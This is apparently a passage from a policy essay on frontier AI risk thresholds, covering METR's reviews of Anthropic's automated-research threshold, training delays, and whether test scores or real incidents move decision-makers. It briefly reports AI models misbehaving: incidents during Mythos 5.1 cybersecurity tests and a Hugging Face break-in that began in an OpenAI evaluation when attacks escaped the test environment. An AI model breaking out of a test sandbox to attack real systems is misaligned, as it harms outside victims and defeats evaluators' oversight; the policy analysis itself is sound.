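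The August *Risk Report* lists further changes since the previous report to Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Such changes can be reasonable, because companies wrote the early thresholds before they knew what dangerous models would look like, and a threshold that measures the wrong thing should be replaced. But the 2025 assessment found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell such weakening from reasonable updating without a record of the changes and the reasons for them. A company could make its motives easier to judge by applying a new threshold only to models it has not yet begun to test.

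### Anthropic and the factor of two

In autumn 2026, Anthropic's threshold for automated research showed how hard it can be to tell whether a company has crossed a threshold it set for itself. Anthropic reaches the threshold when AI speeds up its work enough to produce two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time it reaches that point, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

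According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February Risk Report relied substantially on internal evidence, including a survey of 16 staff about their use of AI. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about risk. It criticised the survey's small size and how Anthropic framed the questions, and cited its own earlier research showing that people answer such questions unreliably.

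In its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this public report with a private version that METR also saw. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a speedup above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

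The public statement was compatible with Anthropic's private estimate, but it understated how close the company might be to the threshold. It left out the same kind of uncertainty as the remark that a model with a score of 12 out of 40 "came in under the threshold". Anthropic and METR disagreed less about the danger than about whether the models had crossed the threshold. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but those models had plausibly crossed the threshold.

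No available measurement could distinguish a true factor of 1.97 from one of 2.03. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores suggested that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes that different assumptions about how hard the tasks were gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. These figures also measure the whole acceleration, and METR subjectively estimated that about 80% of it was due to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the non-public evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

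Anthropic's official position then changed within days. In an amended filing for its stock market listing, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It also admitted that it had not always noticed major accelerations immediately, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. On November 9, it wrote in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On November 10, it announced in another filing that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on its observations of current models.

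Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both documents can be right, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's direction. The threshold covers acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as acceleration it has already seen. Including expected acceleration lets the company prepare before a more powerful model exists, which helps when models improve this quickly. But outsiders can't check a forecast based on unpublished data. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra took her colleagues' findings and Anthropic's policy to mean that the company had already crossed the threshold.

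On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. The company would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable, though it could use the model for safety research during that time.

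The dates don't support the conclusion that METR's finding or the threshold caused the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in a filing on October 26, before METR published and before Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold. METR had been working with the company's data since August, so its questions may have influenced the decision to delay, or Anthropic's leaders may have acted on the same internal figures without METR. The threshold could have contributed to the 14-day rule, which came after Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

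Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can confirm when training starts. This is a fair criticism of the delay as a safety measure, but the filing is still some evidence that the delay was real, because false statements to investors carry legal penalties.

### Does a result need a decision attached?

Some people doubt that evaluation results influence policymakers much. Political interest in AI safety has risen and fallen for other reasons, including elections and competition between countries. Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* contrasts Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 with its successor in Paris in early 2025, where US Vice President JD Vance said he was not there to talk about AI safety. Interest fell between the two summits even though AI models had become more capable. The city trials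 support the same doubt, since the strength of the evidence made little difference to what cities adopted.

Another explanation is that most results don't require anyone to make a decision. A minister who learns that models have become twice as good at hacking may believe it but have no measure to approve. The Brazilian mayors, by contrast, learned about something they could order the following week.

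The AI record fits this explanation better, though it is small and selected. When OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached its Critical level, its framework already called for stronger safeguards. In June, after Amazon's warning about Fable 5, US officials had a specific product to restrict. A result can lead to action without a decision attached to it, as when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview even though its policy didn't require it. Dallaire's cable shows that attaching a decision doesn't always lead to action either.

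Agreeing in advance what action a result will trigger probably helps most when the action is cheap and within the recipient's power. If the action is expensive, such as stopping a training run, a threshold may only postpone the argument about whether to act until a model approaches it, and the company can then change the threshold.

Decisions can also become automatic. If a company adds the same filter to every new model whatever the score, it may be acting prudently, but the test isn't influencing the decision. To check whether an evaluation matters, the company could ask its leaders beforehand what they would do after a high score and after a low one. If the answers are the same, it could skip the test or choose a more useful one.

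### Test results and real incidents

Real incidents seem to prompt leaders to act more reliably than test scores do. Anthropic, for example, raised its assessment of misalignment risk for Mythos 5.1 after the incidents during cybersecurity tests, even though the model's sandbox results were better than its predecessor's. This was reasonable, because the incidents revealed behaviour that the company had not expected from the earlier tests.

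The effect of the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is harder to isolate. OpenAI paused work on Astra soon afterwards, but by then it also had a worrying test result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* presents Amodei's September call for an industry slowdown as a response to that year's hacking incidents. According to Brinsa, however, the concern Amodei put first was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. The break-in may have made others more willing to listen to a worry he already had.

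The break-in began during a cybersecurity evaluation. If the test environment had contained the attempts, OpenAI might have reported them as a percentage in a system card. Once there was a victim, people could see that something had gone wrong without having a threshold explained to them, and OpenAI could not decide alone whether the event became public.

Incidents can also end a long political deadlock. The US Congress had argued for about 14 years over who should pay for oil spills when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland found that earthquakes led to more policy discussion in Congress than hurricanes did. He attributed this partly to earthquake scientists and engineers, who were already organised and had proposals ready.

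Whittlestone similarly advises AI policy specialists to write detailed proposals now, including ones that no government would currently adopt, because an incident could suddenly increase political interest. Evaluators could contribute by working out which measures would have stopped the dangerous behaviour in their tests. Otherwise, a government that has just suffered an attack will have to choose measures in a hurry, perhaps without knowing which ones work.

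Waiting for incidents is still a poor way to manage risk. Whether an incident happens, and how bad it is, depends partly on luck, and leaders may focus on the danger that has just appeared and neglect others. The Hugging Face break-in gave them little new information about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The first clear incident of that kind could be an epidemic, so leaders who want to prevent it will have to act on test results.
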